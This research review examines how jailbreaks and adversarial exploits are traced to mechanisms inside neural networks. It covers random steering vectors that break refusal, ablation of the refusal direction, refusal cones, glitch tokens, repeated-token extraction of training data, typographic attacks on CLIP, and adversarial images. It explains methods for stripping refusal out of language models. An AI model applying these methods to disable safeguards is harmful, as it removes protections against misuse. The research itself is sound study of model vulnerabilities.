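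In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to the residual stream at a middle layer of each model while it handled 100 harmful requests. In the February 2026 revision, Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the requests without an added vector and with an average of 4.6 per cent under a random vector. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, compliance rose from zero to an average of 3.8 per cent.

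These averages are small, but they are the baseline for judging other vectors. On Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke at least five requests each. Suppose a researcher adds a "villain" vector under the same conditions and it also breaks at least five. Even if the villain explanation made this result certain, a random vector would produce it with probability 0.387, so the likelihood ratio favoring the villain explanation is at most 1/0.387, or about 2.6. The result would be much harder to dismiss if the vector broke 90 requests.

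Features from a sparse autoencoder had similar or slightly stronger effects than random vectors. The most effective feature produced harmful replies to 35 requests, and one of the more effective features represented a harmless concept, brand identity. A researcher who had tested only a feature labelled "deception" and seen a few harmful replies would have been tempted to explain them by the label.

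The successful vectors may have worked because they happened to point against the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues checked the 30 most harmful features and found an average cosine similarity to that direction of 0.027, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. This counts against direct overlap as the explanation for those features, though they did not report the same check for random vectors. The refusal signal may still have weakened, because later layers compute from the disturbed stream and could produce a weaker signal even if the added vector had no component along the refusal direction. Measuring the signal in those layers, with and without the vector, would help to settle this.

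Li and colleagues tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, and found a much closer connection between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and its effect on jailbreaks. In five of their six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it helped a simple jailbreak, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such pattern. The two findings are compatible because these vectors overlapped with the refusal direction to varying degrees, whereas the features in *The Rogue Scalpel* hardly overlapped with it.

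But a strong correlation doesn't show that the overlap caused the damage. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) removed the refusal component from similar vectors, which undid only 13 to 45 per cent of the average rise in attack success, depending on the model.

### A conflicting result from rotation

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) seems to have found the opposite of *The Rogue Scalpel*. Its method picks a plane in activation space and rotates the part of each activation that lies in it. Rotation in a plane built from refusal directions moved models from refusing to complying and back. Rotation in a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect on five of six models, while the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, behaved erratically and often wrote incoherent text.

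The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the change to the activations. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors 0.75 times as long as the average activation for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.5 times for Qwen2.5 7B. A rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane of rotation. In a space of *d* dimensions, the part in a random plane is typically √(2/*d*) times as long as the whole activation, which for *d* = 4,096 is 2.2 per cent. Rotating that part by 180 degrees moves the activation by twice as much, 4.4 per cent of its length. The vectors added to Llama were about 17 times as large as that movement.

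This also weakens the random plane as a control in Vu and Nguyen's own study. A plane chosen because harmful and harmless requests differ along it should contain more of the activation than a random plane does, so rotating by the same angle changes the activation more. The comparison therefore varies both the size and the direction of the change, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

The comparison is harder because the studies intervened at different layers. Korznikov and colleagues intervened at a single layer, and found the middle layers most vulnerable and the late ones much less so. Vu and Nguyen rotated activations before every attention and feed-forward step, so many small changes could have accumulated. The two versions of *The Rogue Scalpel* show how much such choices matter. The headline range for random vectors was 2 to 27 per cent in the first version and 1 to 13 per cent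 in the second. The first version's average for Qwen2.5 7B was 10 per cent, at three times the second version's dose and an earlier layer.

Scoring probably doesn't explain why Vu and Nguyen saw a smaller effect. One of their measures was phrase matching, which would count gibberish as a success, while the judge in *The Rogue Scalpel* was told to mark all incoherent replies as safe. That makes the 4.6 per cent a cautious figure. When people checked 100 Llama replies that this judge had called harmful, they disagreed with six, which would lower the average only to about 4.3 per cent. However, marking incoherent replies as safe hides how badly a vector has damaged the model. If a vector made 5 per cent of replies harmful and 50 per cent unreadable, the published rate would show only the 5 per cent.

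The results may also disagree less than they seem to. Vu and Nguyen tested 104 requests, so a rate of 4 per cent would mean about four harmful replies, which would look like almost no effect on a chart that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A direct test would apply additions and rotations of equal size to the same models and requests, and use the same judge.

Failure to steer a model can also come from a weak method. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that the rotation used in *Angular Steering* changes the length of activations. Applied at selected layers, it got two small Qwen models to comply with fewer than 3 per cent of requests, while a version that preserved length reached 74 and 85 per cent. But Vu and Nguyen showed that their own set-up worked in the refusal plane, so its failure in a random plane is stronger evidence than a failure alone would be.

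### The controls

Each of the following controls targets a different rival explanation.

| Control | Rival it can remove | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified requests, with as many tries | Repetition alone produced the successes | The attack works on clearly more requests |
| Random vectors of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have worked | The chosen vector beats nearly all of them |
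| Harmless content in the same wrapper | The wrapper confuses the model, or the model reacts to the wrapper itself | The model handles the harmless content normally |
| The same test on the base model | The behaviour comes from ordinary text prediction and owes nothing to safety training | The base model behaves differently |
| A range of doses | The effect appears only when activations leave their normal range | The effect appears at ordinary doses and grows with the dose |
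| Held-out requests | The researchers fitted the attack to the requests they tested | The attack works on requests that had no part in its design |

Random vectors need to match the chosen one in size, layer and the tokens they affect, and a handful is not enough. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions had no systematic effect on how often a model declined to answer, but this result comes from a single run. If the true effect is around 4 per cent, a small test will often miss it. A random vector may also be too weak a comparison, because it points mostly in directions where real activations seldom vary. Adding features with unrelated meanings, as Korznikov and colleagues did, is a stricter test. One can also shuffle the labels before training a probe and then steer with the direction it finds, which keeps the whole procedure and removes only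 the information that supposedly matters.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) combines the shuffled-label control with three random directions and a range of doses. None of these four control directions changed the results at a dose smaller than the activations. At a very large dose, one random direction removed many of the model's refusals. An experimenter who tested only the large dose could easily have attributed an effect of the vector's size to its meaning. Compliance also need not rise steadily with dose. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, it rose and then fell as the text lost coherence.

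Testing harmless content in the same wrapper has already changed the interpretation of two 2023 results, Claude's refusal of the AIM role-play and GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure with Base64. The same control is just as useful for studying activations. If a role-play prompt weakens the harm signal, researchers should also measure how it shifts the activations on a harmless request, because a long story may shift them whatever it asks for. The difference between the two shifts is better evidence about harm than either shift alone.

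Comparison with the base model matters because many jailbreaks exploit tendencies the network had before it was trained to refuse. A base model will often continue a response that begins by agreeing to a request, so a successful prefill on the chat model may reveal little about its safety training. The comparison has to account for format, since a base model may handle the chat template badly for reasons unrelated to safety.

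Testing on held-out requests guards against selection that makes a success easy to find but hard to interpret. Li and Kasneci held out whole types of attack. They learned a direction from three jailbreak templates, removed it from their steering vectors, and tested the result on those templates as well as on optimised suffixes and two other automated attacks. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success fell to its original level or below, even for the held-out attacks.

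Korznikov and colleagues averaged several random vectors that had each made a model comply with one request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests, which were held out. Across models, the averaged vector produced about four times as much compliance as ordinary random vectors, although it produced less on Qwen2.5 32B. Averaging unrelated random vectors should only give another random vector, so the increase suggests that the successful vectors shared a component that weakens refusal, rather than each damaging the network in a different way.

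## Which exploits have been traced to a cause inside the network?

Few studies run all of these controls, but researchers have traced several exploits far enough into the network to compare rival explanations. The oldest case involves image classifiers. An adversarial image has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Attackers usually make these images with projected gradient descent, which computes how each pixel affects the classifier's error, changes the image in many small steps towards a chosen wrong label, and keeps the total change under a fixed limit.

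*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial images exploit faint patterns in ordinary photographs that predict the label. People can't see these patterns, but classifiers use them because training rewards only accuracy. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial images as accidents of a particular classifier, caused by too little training data or by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the paper defines a feature *f* as useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can turn that average negative by making the worst permitted change to each image.

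Both explanations predict that attacks will succeed, so Ilyas and colleagues tested them by using the attack to build a training set. They perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a cat might be perturbed invisibly towards "dog" and labelled "dog". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations only exploited a quirk of the original classifier, the new one should have learnt nothing useful about real dogs.

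| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and labelled as it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed other class and labelled as it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The random version leaves another explanation open, because the perturbation might strengthen some visible feature of the new class just enough for a classifier to learn from it. The fixed version rules this out. If every cat carries the label "dog", the visible animal reliably predicts the wrong answer, and a classifier that relied on it would call real cats dogs and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent therefore requires patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs. Engstrom,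 Ilyas and colleagues (2019) state in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment would have come out differently if adversarial images exploited only features that don't generalise.

This still left open whether all adversarial images work that way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that they don't, by designing perturbations that fool one classifier while leaving others unaffected. Each step of the attack reduced the sum

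error of the attacked classifier on the wrong label + average error of ten other classifiers on the true label

The ten classifiers had the same design as the attacked one but started training from different random weights. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with every image moved to the next class.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
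| Fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled set | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy if the shifted labels count as correct | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The two attacks succeed almost equally often, but a new classifier learns something useful about ordinary images only from the standard attack's perturbations. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new classifier learnt from the visible objects instead, which is why it scored 75.9 per cent on the shifted labels. The same kind of exploit can have either cause, depending on how the attacker searched. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and replied that they had claimed only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability.

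Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated both results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, then measured how common each cause is. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different starting weights and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' average output. They compared this change with the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. When attackers could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale, 64.3 per cent of successful perturbations changed the output by less than a tenth of that difference, and so looked like quirks of one classifier. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at a limit of 3/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Whether a researcher concludes that adversarial images are mostly quirks could therefore depend on the strength of the attacks tested.

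*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the faint patterns are useful outside classifiers trained on labels, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the objection as saying that they are useful only under such supervised training. This limits how far the finding generalises, but the finding still applies to supervised classifiers, which are the networks that the attacks fooled. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered photographs on which standard classifiers do worse than ones trained to resist attacks, and attributes these errors to the same kind of faint feature.

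### Superposition as an account of adversarial images

Non-robust features are a claim about the data. They don't explain how a network represents the patterns, or why a particular small change should have such a large effect. More recent work looks for the answer in superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the directions, each of length one, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the strengths of the features in an input, then reading feature *j* gives

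reading of *j* = *aⱼ* + sum over the other features *i* of *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*)

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading. It normally stays small because few features are active at once. Suppose feature *j* has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. A natural image that activates three of them at strength 0.1 adds only 0.03 to the reading, but an attacker who activates all 50 at the same strength adds 0.5.

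In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they made features active less often, the networks represented more of them and became easier to attack. Training on adversarial inputs had the reverse effect and reduced the number of features per neuron. Changing how often features are active doesn't isolate the effect of superposition, because it also changes the inputs, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the effect.

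In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the most damaging perturbation from the arrangement of features in a small linear classifier. Gradient attacks found perturbations with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this prediction. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. In a linear network, a gradient attack should come close to it whether or not the classes interfere.

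Their test of removing superposition is more convincing. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learnt directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding dimensions also gives a network more capacity, so they ran another test in which they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The network became more vulnerable. They also raised the rate at which attacks transferred between independently trained networks from 5 to 98 per cent, using correlations in the training data that forced the networks into similar arrangements.

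The evidence is much weaker for realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, then used the output weights to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If attacks succeed about as easily when interference has little effect on their pattern, this kind of interference probably isn't the main reason they succeed. It could still matter in earlier layers, where nobody knows the true features in advance.

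Studies also disagree about whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of it. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spread across an autoencoder's features. In their version of ResNet-18, adversarial training cut the estimate by up to half in early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in deep ones. Across smaller networks, the estimate tended to rise when the task was easy and the network relatively large, and to fall when the task was hard or the network small. Robustness can therefore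 improve while this measure of superposition increases. Neither method counts a network's features directly, so the disagreement may come partly from the measurements.

The two accounts may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that the network uses, which would explain why a new classifier can learn from them. On that view, the relabelling experiment is evidence against quirks but does not help choose between non-robust features and superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the accounts in a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's limit depended on the size of the whole input. The attacker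 could therefore make a change about five times as large as a weak feature's maximum value, so the network gained little by keeping the weak features. The result shows that the accounts can be connected in this way, but the set-up almost guaranteed that outcome.

Other explanations for adversarial examples are still possible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes them to the very large number of dimensions along which an image can vary while a network still assigns it to the same concept. So far, superposition has been shown to cause adversarial examples in small networks, and it may contribute to them in large ones.

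### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To classify a photograph, a user compares its scores for captions such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". That year, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. They also showed that a handwritten label reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. The neurons suggested that the label worked by activating the same neuron as a real iPod would.

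*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports that adding misleading words to images cut CLIP's average accuracy on ten sets of ordinary images from 61.6 to 34.6 per cent. A neuron that responds to both a word and an object may only be where two signals meet. CLIP might use one set of components to recognise objects and another to read, with the reading components carrying the word into its final summary of the image. If so, switching off the reading components should weaken the attack without much affecting ordinary recognition. If the same components did both jobs throughout, switching them off should damage ordinary recognition as well.

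*Dyslexify* (2025) ran this test by switching off attention heads in CLIP's later layers, without retraining the model. These heads pass information about written text to the token CLIP uses to summarise the image. Accuracy on images with misleading words rose by up to about 20 percentage points on one benchmark, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. This is good evidence that the heads cause a substantial part of the error. The result is compatible with the 2021 account, because the heads may well supply the word to the neurons that Goh and colleagues found. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reduced the effect of the attacks, by suppressing autoencoder features instead of heads.

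A defence can work without locating the cause. Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP's weights alone and inserts a learnt token before the class name in the caption. This raised accuracy on images with misleading words added from 34.6 to 44.1 per cent. Because the defence changes only the text that CLIP compares with the image, its success is weak evidence of where CLIP goes wrong. *Dyslexify* provides better evidence because it changed the components that its explanation identified as the cause.

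### "Glitch" tokens

Developers set a language model's vocabulary of tokens before its main training begins, often using different text from the training data. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins noticed odd entries in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they prompted GPT-3 models to repeat one of these tokens, the output was often an evasion, an insult or an unrelated word.

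Rumbelow and Watkins speculated that the tokens behind these replies had entered the vocabulary from text that was largely missing from the models' training data. That would be a simpler cause than a strange learnt association with the name, or safety training that had marked the token as forbidden.

That explanation can be tested against the network's weights. Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text, so a token that never appears keeps roughly the random vector it started with, apart from any general shrinking of the weights. Output vectors are different, because training constantly lowers the probability of every token that isn't the next one. Tokens that are never the next one therefore all get much the same adjustments, and their output vectors end up alike. Neither pattern would be expected if the model had learnt a special meaning for the token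 from many examples.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) used such signs in the weights to flag suspicious tokens automatically, then tested those tokens by asking models to repeat them. It found under-trained tokens in many model families, not only those using OpenAI's vocabulary. The decisive check used OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. The tokens that looked under-trained in the weights were the ones that seldom or never appeared in that text. Researchers could count these appearances without running the exploit, so they could not have fitted the proposed cause to the model's strange replies.

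Lack of training on these tokens explains why models fail to repeat them, but not why a model responds to one with an insult and to another with an unrelated word. An almost random input vector is unlike those the network was trained on, and the particular reply may depend on arbitrary details of that vector. It would therefore be a mistake to read the reply as a clue to the token's meaning.

### Repeated words and attention sinks

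In late 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes produced unrelated text, including long verbatim passages from its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they suspected that the repetition worked like the marker that separates documents during pretraining. A model learns to ignore everything before that marker, so a similar signal might make it ignore the conversation and start a new document.

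A more mundane possibility was that the model lost track during an unusually long and monotonous output. To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed to find what the repetition did inside a network whose internals they could inspect. Yona and colleagues did this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) and linked the effect of repetition to attention sinks. In many language models, later tokens direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. The first token serves as a harmless default when an attention head has nothing relevant to attend to, and models depend on it to write fluently. For this to work, the network's early layers have to detect which token is first.

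Long repetition interferes with this detection, and the reason follows from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the current token and earlier ones:

output = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*, where the weights *w* sum to 1

The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own vector *u*. If every token so far is the same word and the vectors carry no information about position, then all the vectors in the first layer equal *u*, and their average is *u* whatever the weights are. The hundredth copy therefore has the same output as a first token. If other text precedes the repetition, the match is only approximate, but it improves as the copies make up more of the average.

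Yona and colleagues found that the network treats repeated tokens as attention sinks, which disrupts its output. They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they disturbed the circuit that produces attention sinks using sequences without simple repetition. These caused similar failures, which would not be expected if monotony were the cause. Second, they made a targeted change to the circuit that largely removed the problem without harming the model's general performance.

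The 2023 suspicion was partly right, since repeated tokens do come to resemble the beginning of a text. But the evidence for the mechanism comes from open models, not from ChatGPT, whose weights are not public. The mechanism is also a better explanation of why a model abandons its task than of why the text that follows is sometimes memorised. Whether that text is memorised depends on what the model stored in training, which the attention-sink circuit does not determine.

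### Using a circuit to predict an attack

In the remaining case, the researchers began with the mechanism. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". By patching and ablating attention heads, they identified a circuit with three main steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, "John". S-inhibition heads then stop the later "name-mover" heads from attending to that name, and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

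If this account is right and the circuit rejects a name because it is a duplicate, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make the network more likely to reject the correct answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short natural sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small scored the wrong name above the right one in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary sentences, but in about 23 per cent of those with the extra mention of the correct name. As a control, they added a further mention of the wrong name instead, and the rate stayed below 1 per cent, so a longer prompt or an added name alone did not cause the errors.

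These rates come from comparing only the two names. A stricter measure, which also counts a prediction of any other word as an error, gives a higher error rate. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small completed 79.7 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

The prediction could easily have failed but came true, though it supports the general method more strongly than it supports the role of the particular heads. Anyone who suspected that GPT-2 avoids names it has already seen twice could have made the same prediction without examining the network's internals. Wang and colleagues say that enough effort could have found these inputs without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model produces the errors. A stronger test would be to check whether the S-inhibition heads act against "Mary" on these inputs, and whether restoring the heads' normal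 output corrects the errors. Later work has begun to examine components during attacks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a 2024 study by García-Carrasco and colleagues that located the parts of GPT-2 small affected by adversarial inputs.

### Why some of these explanations are more secure

The explanation of glitch tokens is the best supported of the five, largely because researchers could measure the supposed cause separately from the exploit. They have no equivalent way to measure superposition in large image classifiers, which is why two studies of ResNet-18 could reach opposite conclusions about how adversarial training affects it.

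Direct intervention also helped greatly in identifying causes. Switching off reading heads in CLIP and repairing the circuit for attention sinks both changed the proposed cause without changing the attack. Nakkiran instead changed the attack, removing the useful features from the perturbation while keeping its success rate near 99 per cent. In each experiment, the rival explanation predicted a different result.

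Most jailbreaks are harder to trace to a cause because the competing explanations involve harm, refusal or character, which researchers can't count in a training set the way they can count a token.

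## Does losing refusal after removing one direction show that refusal is one direction?

Researchers have come closer to locating refusal than harm or character. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of 13 chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Refusal might be that direction, but a more complicated mechanism might also fail when it loses one direction. The result therefore supports the simpler explanation only if a more complicated mechanism would probably have kept working.

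### Finding the direction

The refusal direction is a difference between two averages. The harmful requests included one for help with cheating in online exams, and the harmless ones included one for a Memorial Day speech. For each layer *l* and each template token *i* after the request, Arditi and colleagues calculated

*r*(*i*, *l*) = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

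Each combination of token and layer gives one candidate direction. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. The researchers tested each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests, measuring the odds that the model would begin with a word that usually opens a refusal. They picked the candidate whose removal lowered these odds most on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to make refusal likely on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, because an edit close to the output might only stop the model from producing words like "I".

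The best of 160 candidates will usually perform better on the requests used to select it than on others, so Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen vector on new requests. For ablation, they removed the component along *r̂*, the chosen vector scaled to length one, from every activation at every layer and token. For addition, they added the full vector at only the layer it came from, which moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

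The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made them answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Apart from one test of truthfulness, scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1 per cent on average, so a general loss of ability can't explain the change.

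### Controlling refusal and locating it

Ablation shows that the models needed the component along this line to refuse the test requests, and addition shows that supplying it is enough to cause a refusal. Together, these results are strong evidence that intervening on this line controls refusal.

Losing refusal after removing one direction does not show that the network represents refusal only along that direction. It could also use other directions that depend on the removed one, just as the separate circuits in a building's rooms all depend on the main cable.

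We also can't conclude that the direction represents harm, or refusal itself. Suppose a harm feature lies along a unit vector *h* and a refusal feature along a perpendicular unit vector *f*, and harmful requests activate both equally. The mean difference then points halfway between them, along (*h* + *f*)/√2. Removing this direction from the activation *h* + *f* removes both features, so the model would stop refusing. Adding it would add some of both, which could cause a refusal. The direction would pass both tests without being either feature. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an "existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

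### The edited models that still refused

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusal exists only along this direction. They tested edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Edited model | With the default system prompt | Without it |
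|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Llama 2 7B, the system prompt reduced the number of harmful answers from 127 to 36. Some of the other replies may have been weak or evasive, but most of the drop probably came from refusals. The edit left nothing along *r̂* at any layer or token, so refusal must also depend on other information, at least for this model and prompt.

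Arditi and colleagues first suspected that the difference came from the wording of the system prompts. Llama 2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. But when they gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, harmful answers fell only from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent for the 7B model and from 84.3 to 78.0 per cent for the 14B model. They then tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models. Harmful answers averaged 30.0 per cent for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7 per cent for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts.

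If they are right, Llama 2 may have a second way of refusing, in which it follows an explicit instruction and doesn't need the direction. Or it may refuse in the same way but along a different direction when a system prompt is present, since the templates used to find the original direction contained none. Recomputing the direction with the system prompt in place would help distinguish these explanations. If the new direction matched the old one, the second explanation would lose its main support.

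### What the rival accounts predict

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how refusal might be arranged in activation space. Under all of them, removing one well-chosen direction can stop many refusals, but they differ on what else should happen.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One feature | Different kinds of refusal give nearly the same direction, and directions at right angles to it have no control over refusal |
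| A cone of directions | Several directions at right angles to each other control refusal, as do mixtures of them, and removing more of them stops more refusals |
| An affine function (one with a zero point that can lie anywhere) | Setting the component along the line to its usual harmless level works better than setting it to zero |
| A mixture of topic, harm and refusal | The direction depends on the requests used to compute it, and matching their topics weakens its effect |

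These accounts can overlap. An affine function may still use a single line, and a mixture may contain one refusal feature or several.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions by gradient descent instead of by subtracting averages. They began with a random vector and adjusted it until adding or removing it had the desired effects on refusal, with little change to ordinary answers. They then looked for several vectors *b*₁ to *bₙ*, all at right angles, such that every combination of the form

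λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*bₙ*, with no λ below zero

had the same effects. Such a set of combinations is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen2.5 family, more of the directions they sampled worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller models.

A cone alone does not rule out a single feature. Suppose only *r̂* matters, and *s* is an irrelevant direction perpendicular to it. The vectors (*r̂* + *s*)/√2 and (*r̂* − *s*)/√2 are perpendicular, but each is only 45 degrees from *r̂*. Removing either one halves a signal along *r̂*, which might be enough to stop the model refusing. The search could then find a two-dimensional cone around one feature.

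Wollschläger and colleagues also found a refusal direction at right angles to the mean-difference direction, so the two don't overlap. However, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute from the altered activations. Two directions at right angles can therefore still belong to the same chain of computation.

They then applied a stricter test, in which two directions count as "representationally independent" if removing one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition, and removing any one of them stopped refusals significantly more often than intervening on random vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the mean-difference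 direction. Removing several mean-difference directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

The gain from removing independent directions together is the best evidence here against a single feature. If refusal were one feature, further removals should have no effect once it was completely removed. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, generated by intervening on the mean-difference direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A search over thousands of adjustable numbers might also find directions that disrupt refusal but that the model never uses in ordinary conversation. They showed that a prompt can affect one of the independent directions by suppressing it with a suffix, but they had optimised the suffix for that purpose.

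### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are harmless but incomplete, or that they can't carry out. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

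Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. On Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusals of harmful requests to at least 92 per cent and of harmless ones to at least 93 per cent. Both rates began at 50 per cent because of how Joad and colleagues chose the test set. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. One led the model to emphasise that it wasn't human, and another led it to briefly express confusion.

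Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses. Rates near 100 per cent are poor evidence of this, because strong and weak directions are hard to distinguish at that level, although the team reports the same general pattern at lower doses. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests on Qwen 7B, which had almost no effect, leaving refusals at 50 per cent for harmful requests and 47 per cent for harmless ones.

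Ablation showed larger differences. On a test set that pooled the categories, removing a direction computed from a single category reversed between 0 and 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81 per cent. Some single-category directions reversed many more refusals on Qwen 7B, up to 73.5 per cent, but the mixed direction was the most effective on all three models.

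A calculation shows why mixing the categories might help. Suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that category, and that the specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. If two such directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the shared and specific parts are equally long, and each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the shared part. Averaging 11 such directions shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared one and raises the similarity to 0.96. One direction can therefore remove most refusals even if no single category's direction is a good estimate of it.

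Sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern. Some features were common to many kinds of refusal, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few. But Joad and colleagues examined the activations at a single token just before the reply. At that point the model was about to start every refusal with one of a few similar phrases, so the shared features may be involved in producing a refusal rather than in deciding to refuse.

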